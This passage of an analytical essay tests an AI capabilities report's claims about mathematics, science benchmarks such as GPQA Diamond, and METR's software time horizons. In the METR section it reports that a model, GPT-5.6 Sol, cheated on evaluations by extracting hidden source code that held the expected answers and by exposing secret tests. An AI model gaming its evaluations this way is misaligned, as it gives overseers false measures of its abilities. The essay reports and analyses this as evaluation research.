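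### The "novel insight" item

The Report's table lists two kinds of problems in mathematics and science that AI could not solve: those that need heavy compositional reasoning and those that need novel insight. The Riemann proof shows that AI can now solve the first kind. It is hard to think of heavier compositional reasoning than a proof of 17 million lines in which one wrong step could invalidate everything that depends on it.

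Novel insight is harder to judge, because Bengio and colleagues do not define it. An idea that solves a problem after 167 years of failed attempts must count as new in some sense. But Alpöge is an expert who steered the search, and because there is no readable proof, other mathematicians can't easily tell how much of the insight was his.

A second problem gives a cleaner test because the model supplied the central idea and the proof is short enough for people to study. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. If you spin a ball, the line through its poles stays where it is. The problem asks whether, in a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, every well-behaved linear transformation similarly keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The paper describes a transformation that does not, so the answer is no. According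 to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

Two days later OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any shape that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously, without tearing, also matches it smoothly, without creases. The papers construct "exotic" spheres for which every match has a crease. GeekRadar reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

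Both results are counterexamples, and finding one means building an object that experts had looked for and missed, or had assumed could not exist. That is novel insight in any ordinary sense, so the item in the Report's table is out of date. It probably was some months before December, since Williams mentions that in September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The year that Marcus thought too short for world-class AI mathematicians to appear had ended only a few months before then.

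The finding does hold in a weaker form. Anthropic and OpenAI used internal models for the two December results, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done at the olympiad in 2025, so a member of the public could not have got these proofs by asking a chatbot. Companies announce the problems their systems solve but rarely list the ones their systems failed to solve, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. The evidence supports only the claim that these systems "can sometimes solve" such problems.

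### The search for high-rank curves

AI has done very well on an older problem without any new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists want to know its rational solutions, in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational solution. Repeating this kind of construction produces infinitely many more.

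All the rational solutions of this curve come from that single starting point, so its *rank* is 1. A curve that needs two independent starting points has rank 2, and so on. High ranks are extremely rare, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, recounted the search in its 19 November 2026 edition. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. Eighteen years later, in 2024, he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and his Anthropic colleague Ava Howell announced a curve of rank 30 and another of rank 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days to break the record. Samuel Li, an engineer at Samsung who searches for such curves in his spare time, estimates that he and others have since searched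 about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found three with a rank of at least 32.

All these records depend on a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. He found that certain surfaces, sliced in the right way, yield curves of unusually high rank. Li has found several new surfaces that work about as well, which is a real advance but extends the same method. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told Quanta that AI is "now a real participant in the search", and that a human constructed the geometric object behind the records two decades ago.

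Quanta's headline presents the race as a sign of AI's current limits. That is true of the larger question of whether ranks can grow forever. If they can't, searching for curves will never prove it. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks an answer would take a new idea. But mathematicians don't have that idea either, so the case is weak evidence that AI falls short of them. It is better evidence against assuming that a sudden run of AI records must come from a hidden breakthrough. Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week after August to advertise a secret method, but those records did not come.

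## Judging the comparison with PhD-level experts

According to PR Newswire, leading AI systems in 2025 "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks". The Report names only one such benchmark, GPQA Diamond. It cites the 2023 paper that introduced the test to support the comparison, but doesn't give the experts' score. Whether the claim holds depends on who those experts were and how well they did.

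### How researchers built GPQA

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), each with four possible answers. Other experts, who had a PhD in the relevant field or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. Highly skilled people from outside the field had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average. They scored 34%, nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

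One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a slightly blurred energy, and the blur is roughly a constant of nature divided by the lifetime:

6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s ÷ 10⁻⁹ s ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ eV

Only one of the four options, 10⁻⁴ eV, is larger than this, so it must be the answer. A physicist would find this fairly routine, but a biologist with a search engine might not know which formula to look for. Having options also makes the question much easier, because a rough estimate is enough to choose between them.

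GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule favours questions that are hard for non-experts and have answers that specialists agree on.

### The experts' score

The experts' 65% applies to all 448 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* attaches it to the 198 Diamond questions, which makes the models look further ahead than they are. On Diamond, the experts who checked the questions scored 81.3%, according to labindex, an anonymous catalogue of benchmarks. (A literal reading of the selection rule would give them 100%, so the researchers probably let in some questions that an expert first got wrong.)

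But 81.3% is probably too high for experts in general, because the researchers chose the questions partly by whether these same experts answered them correctly. Suppose an expert guesses on ten questions and gets three right. Those three have a good chance of being included in Diamond, while most of the other seven are dropped. A new expert who also has to guess on those three probably wouldn't get them all right.

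OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a fairer comparison, for which the company recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions afresh. These experts scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe: scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 78%. OpenAI announced this milestone in September 2024, before the 2025 Report came out.

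OpenAI's announcement leaves out how many experts took part in the comparison, how long they had, and whether they could use the reference works and software they use at work. OpenAI ran o1 with as much inference-time compute as the model allowed. On a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. There is no such breakdown for the experts, but o1's lead very probably came from physics. OpenAI added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

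### How large a lead has to be

Luck matters on a test of 198 questions. If a model gets 85% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error of its score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. About 95% of the time, the score will land within two standard errors, between 80% and 90%. (The s1 model's gain on this test from thinking longer, three points, is well within that kind of margin.)

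The experts' score has an error too. If OpenAI's experts gave one answer to each question, their 70% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.1

A lead should be about twice that, or eight points, before we can rule out luck with reasonable confidence. The threshold is about seven points against the original checkers' 81.3%. Both thresholds are rough. The comparison is a little more precise than these figures because the models and the experts answered the same questions, but another group of experts might have scored noticeably better or worse.

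Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* has scores for many models from a single tester, which makes them easier to compare than the developers' own figures.

| Model | Score | Lead over OpenAI's recruits (70%) | Lead over the original checkers (81.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.2% | 3.2 | −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91.7% | 21.7 | 10.4 |
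| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 95.5% | 25.5 | 14.2 |

On these figures, o1's lead in 2024 was too small to mean much. Even OpenAI's figure of 78% only puts it at the threshold. The Report's "over 80%" comes from Google's paper on Gemini 2.5. That score clearly beats OpenAI's recruits but only ties with the original checkers. Gemini 3 Pro beat both groups shortly before the Report's cut-off. The press release was therefore right to date the achievement to 2025, although the Report's figure is weaker evidence for it than the scores available by then.

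The highest scores have changed little since. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score that Artificial Analysis lists, 96.3%. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models because so many of them score above 90%.

### What multiple choice hides

A common objection to GPQA is that a model can guess. But guessing actually makes the gap between models and experts look smaller. If someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, the expected score is

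k + (1 − k) / 4

If test-takers guess at random among four options when they don't know the answer, a score of 85% corresponds to knowing 80% of the answers and a score of 70% to knowing 60%, so the 15-point lead becomes 20 points. The objection is stronger if it concerns elimination, since a model that can rule out three options doesn't have to derive the fourth. The question about quantum states, for example, can be answered without working out an exact energy.

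The Report's other figure, over 90% on MMLU, adds little to the comparison with PhDs. MMLU is a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and Bengio and colleagues describe its level as undergraduate. They cite OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, which gives scores of 90.8% for o1 and 92.3% for its preview version. The older GPT-4o already scored 88.0%. The standard error is only about a quarter of a point because there are so many questions, but it doesn't account for any errors in the answer key.

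*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of faulty question. The wording may allow several readings, the answer key may be wrong, or the grading program may reject a correct answer because of its format. GPQA's checks should have removed most of the first two kinds, though probably not all. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models agree with each other and disagree with the key, and found six among 165 Diamond questions. These six may not be errors, since GPQA's writers deliberately included wrong answers that look plausible. According to labindex, Epoch AI has a higher estimate, that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid.

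If that estimate is right, about 16 of the 198 questions are faulty. A perfect scientist would agree with the key on the other 182, or 92%, and on a few of the 16 by chance. GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions, so it must agree with the key on at least nine of the faulty ones. Either there are fewer faulty questions than Epoch AI thought, or the model has learned some of the key's mistakes from its training data. Either way, the last few points on this test are poor evidence of greater scientific ability.

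### Humanity's Last Exam

The objection about multiple choice applies less to Humanity's Last Exam, because most of its 2,500 questions call for a short exact answer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, with questions from specialists around the world. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web, scored 26.6% in February 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

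The rise is real, but the first scores were artificially low because the organisers had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer. The 8% also came from a model without tools.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. The six-point gap between this score and Claude Fable 5.2's doesn't show which version is harder, because the models are different. But the new score came from an outside tester, and it makes bad questions an unlikely explanation for the rise.

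Neither result compares models with experts. The questions cover so many subjects that any one specialist could answer only a small part of them. The scores show that models can answer hard questions outside GPQA's format, in far more fields than a person could.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the work of a professional scientist. The researchers asked theoretical physicists for research problems whose answers nobody had published. Each problem needed an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess, usually a number. The researchers did not filter out problems that AI systems could solve, so the collection is not biased against the models in the way Humanity's Last Exam was at first.

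Most of the problems adapt a known result to a new case. One asks for the "Page time" of a black hole, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing, in a model with four dimensions. A published paper works this out for five. A solver has to find the paper, convert its equations, and write a program that solves them without breaking down at the end points, where they become singular. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes.

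Chandra and colleagues gave five agents the 50 problems without hints, once with web search and once without. The table shows how many each agent solved.

| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.30 per problem and failed on one, which no model solved. That problem was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution depends partly on a loose reading of the terms. Without web search, Astra failed on three more problems and wrongly answered that two of them were impossible.

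In a single run of 50 problems, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%, and Astra's three-problem lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be luck. The problems are also not fully independent. GLM 5.3 did worse with web search mainly because a sign error it made early in a set of linked problems spread through the rest.

The two columns differ surprisingly little, given that many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This makes the models more useful to a physicist, but it also means that some of what looks like reasoning may be recall.

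The best evidence for the comparison with experts came from the marking. The researchers at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, and it made fewer mistakes on the collection than the physicists had made in their original answers. The physicists had chosen the problems themselves and could use any tools they liked, so the usual complaints about GPQA's human baseline don't apply.

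In this comparison, the researchers rechecked answers only where Astra and the answer key disagreed, so they would have missed any error that Astra and the expert both made. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked. Neither weakness seems large enough to overturn the result. For calculations with a definite answer, the Report's comparison with PhD-level experts is now, if anything, too cautious.

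### From answers to research

Chandra and colleagues do not conclude that agents can replace physicists. The problems they set start only after a physicist has built a theory, found a good question to ask of it, and turned the question into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are bad at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is equally interesting. When asked to invent problems, agents dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers couldn't measure this and say that others may have had different experiences.

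People also chose the questions in two of the Report's main examples of AI in research. The first is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A person gives it a starting program and another program that scores solutions. Google's Gemini models then suggest changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version and puts the best ones into the prompts for the next round.

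One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice reduces the 4×4 total to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. These are new results, but the approach needs a program that can score every attempt, and most scientific questions have no such program.

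Biology usually needs a laboratory instead. In *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies*, Swanson and colleagues (2025) wanted to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that would bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. They gave a language model several roles, including lead investigator, immunologist and critic, and had these agents discuss the project in a series of meetings. The human researchers set the goal and gave high-level feedback. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies and put together a chain of specialised programs to choose the mutations.

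The researchers then made and tested 92 of the designs. More than 90% were soluble, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus. This result is useful but far from a medicine. Much of the biological knowledge came from the specialised programs, which fits the Report's remark that such advances often depend on how researchers combine the parts.

Two successes don't show what AI does for science in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, data on more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

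Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. They used general chatbots mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own fields. According to Gamble, nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the early stages of research, experiments and checking delay the rest of the work. Scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output and shifting towards safer questions.

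The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and most of the research team worked for Google, which sells AI. The survey also doesn't measure the quality of the extra research. But the growing backlog is easier to believe, because reporting it does little to promote the product. It also makes sense that a chemist with twice as many ideas and the same laboratory would have more ideas waiting to be tested.

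OpenAI's data on its own users support the same conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. When developing a specific research question, scientists usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of their requests for research tasks, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise.

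In its table of abilities, the Report says AI can contribute to research through tasks such as literature reviews and data analysis. That is still a fair description of how most scientists use it, but it greatly understates what the best models can do when given a well-defined problem.

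## Judging how long a software task an agent can finish

The Report mainly measures progress in coding by the length of the tasks that agents can finish on their own. Bengio and colleagues put this length at about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before, while the press release put it at "multiple hours". Both figures come from the evaluation group METR, and neither is a mistake.

### How METR measures a time horizon

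Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first collected 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program could score. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies about thirty times faster while keeping all its functions.

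The researchers then hired skilled engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. Their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the length is two hours, the square root of one times four. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

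Next, each agent tried each task about eight times. Some tasks have graded scores, and for those the researchers set a pass mark at the level of human performance, so that every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever β is. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 to 20 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 to 10 hours. Solving the formula for an 80% chance of success gives

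80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each step depends on what the agent has already tried.

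### Half an hour or multiple hours

The Report's half hour is an 80% horizon, while the press release's multiple hours are a 50% horizon. The two can differ widely for the same model. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out.

The 50% horizon is better for comparing models because it depends less on the choice of curve. It is also a reasonable guide for someone who can spot a failed attempt at once and loses little from it, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a job and do something else. An agent still fails one time in five at that horizon, so "reliably" is a generous description. If a curve gives a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, extending it to 99% success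 would give a horizon of about 24 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

An agent's chance of success can differ between tasks of the same length, so neither horizon gives its chance on a particular task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the last group.

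### The success rate at four hours

Bengio and colleagues also give a success rate for longer tasks, and it doesn't fit their horizons of 150 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The two horizons determine the slope of the curve:

25 = 150 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β ≈ 0.77

For a task of four hours, or 240 minutes, the formula then gives

1 / (1 + (240 / 150)^0.77) ≈ 1 / (1 + 1.44) ≈ 0.41

But the Report puts the success rate for tasks of that length below 25%. On this curve, the rate doesn't fall to 25% until tasks take about ten hours.

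METR's data support the higher figure. GPT-5's horizons imply a 39% success rate on four-hour tasks. OpenAI's older model o3 had horizons of 92 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, which still imply a 30% success rate. When METR re-estimated GPT-5 on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its 50% horizon rose to 214 minutes, which would mean that it succeeds at four-hour tasks nearly half the time.

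A different curve lowers the estimate somewhat. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If the half-life is 150 minutes, so that the agent succeeds at half of tasks that long, its success rate at four hours would be 0.5^1.6, or 33%. This curve fits the Report's figures less well, since it implies an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, almost double the actual one. A rate below 25% is possible if the true curve is much steeper than METR's, but the published horizons suggest a rate closer to 40%. The Report therefore probably understates what agents could do in 2025.

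### The seven-month doubling

In 2019, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues put o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes (METR's other estimates for it range from 78 to 121), which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

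From this trend, Bengio and colleagues project that agents will do tasks lasting hours by 2027 or 2028 and tasks lasting days by 2030. They must mean the 80% horizon, because the 50% horizon had already passed two hours. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes and doubling every seven months gives these values:

| Date | Projected 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 minutes |
| October 2026 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
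| May 2027 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| December 2027 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| September 2029 | 53 hours |
| April 2030 | 107 hours |

Fifty-three hours is more than six eight-hour working days, so the projection follows from the trend. But it assumes that one doubling time will hold for five years, which is doubtful, and there was already some reason to think that doubling time was too long. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain, and suggested that progress had sped up in 2024.

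### What METR found in 2026

Five days before the Report came out, METR changed its test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a new set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. The old set had 14 of those. METR ran some of the same models on both:

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
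| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The older model's estimate fell and the newer models' estimates rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun the three oldest models. GPT-5's estimate rose by more than an hour although the model had not changed, which gives some idea of how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks.

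A larger jump followed in February 2026, when METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Less than two weeks later, it corrected the figure to 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR explained in a technical note that its curve-fitting program had included a small penalty for steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

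Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but it still made her think her January forecasts were much too conservative. She had guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

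After that, METR's test started to become too easy for the best agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could already do most of them. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its web page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. If they count as successes, the horizon partly measures the agent's skill at breaking the test, but if they count as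 failures, it may miss tasks the agent could have done honestly. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.

METR's newest results date from 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

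A doubling time of 3.6 months means that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the Report's seven months. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had calculated the faster rate from the January data. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer be scaled up as quickly. There was no sign of this slowdown by November.

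The first half of the Report's projection has probably come true early. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about eleven times shorter, at just over an hour. If similar ratios hold for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly four to ten hours. On the seven-month trend, agents would have reached that level between mid-2027 and spring 2028.

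### Too few long tasks

The most serious objection to these figures is that they depend on very few long tasks. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and had estimated how long the others take. No task took longer than 30 hours. A few results can therefore change a leading model's horizon by several hours.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models may have seen them in training. METR checked whether this inflated the scores by leaving those tasks out. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5 to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few eight-hour machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at these, compared with 0% to 50% for the previous version of Claude.

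Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks. METR believes the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks that involve making a program run better. This seems plausible, but it means about two-fifths of the headline figure depended on one type of task that suited the model.

METR responds that its confidence intervals already account for this objection. It calculates them by repeatedly drawing random task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. The results often differ by a factor of two in either direction. Kwa and colleagues also argue that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the estimates for all models together. This is true only up to a point, since the new tasks in January lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer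 ones, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

### How much the curve matters

Other objections are statistical. Agents sometimes fail at tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve treats such failures as almost impossible. Fitting the curve to these failures makes it shallower, which also changes the estimate for long tasks.

METR tested the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A reader who saw only the 50% horizon would conclude that the model had become worse at long tasks, although the only change was better results on short ones.

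Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A version of METR's own curve that gives every model the same slope made the best predictions. METR replies that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more. That is fair, but the estimates stay inside the intervals partly because the intervals are so wide.

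In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

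The easy stretch affects the apparent acceleration. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five or six minutes. Later models had to cross the easy stretch to reach an hour, so doubling times that start from 2023 or 2024 probably exaggerate the underlying improvement. The progress from five hours to twelve, and then to a working week, came after the easy stretch and needs another explanation.

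The human times also introduce error. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are the most likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. One rough correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

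By contrast, leaving out failed human attempts probably makes tasks look shorter than they are. METR averages only the successful attempts, which were just 286 of 558 in the two main groups of tasks, and the people who failed might have succeeded with more time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and got horizons 28 to 47% higher.

ErnestScribbler's more important result is that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks seem twice as long will double every model's horizon, but the horizons will still grow at the same rate. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for one possible error that would change the rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are compared with the short ones.

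The corrections don't consistently favour the sceptics or the enthusiasts. METR's measurements can distinguish a model with a horizon of minutes from one with a horizon of hours, and probably hours from days, but they can't show that a model with a 14-hour horizon is better than one with a 12-hour horizon.

### Whose hours METR counts

METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Each comes with clear instructions and everything the agent needs, and a program checks the result. Real jobs more often have vague goals, missing information and other people involved. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But agents improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. This is evidence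 that progress is not confined to the tidiest tasks, though even METR's messier tasks are scored by a program.

The people METR timed had also never seen the code before, whereas most programmers at work know theirs well. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues looked at a few real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

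On that basis, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a maintainer 40 minutes to two and a half hours, and a 40-hour task might take two to eight hours. The experiment was too small to give an exact conversion, but METR accepts the general point. On its web page, it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

This explains some of the gap that Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found between METR's trend and AI companies' experience. Naam estimated the 80% horizon that the trend implies for models in use at OpenAI and Google, then compared it with how well those models did on the companies' own work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. One figure for OpenAI works out to about 12 minutes.

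Naam's comparison is weaker than it looks because METR had not measured those horizons. He extrapolated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and such extrapolation is least accurate for the newest models. Some of the tasks employees gave the agents may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses himself. Still, even if the difference between contractors and maintainers accounted for a factor of 18, OpenAI's gap would be nearly twofold. Both that difference and the gap are good reasons not to read METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's time.

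### Other kinds of work

The Report's finding is about software and does not necessarily extend to office work in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving cars and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can finish a programming task that takes a person a day might therefore be limited to tasks of a few minutes in another field.

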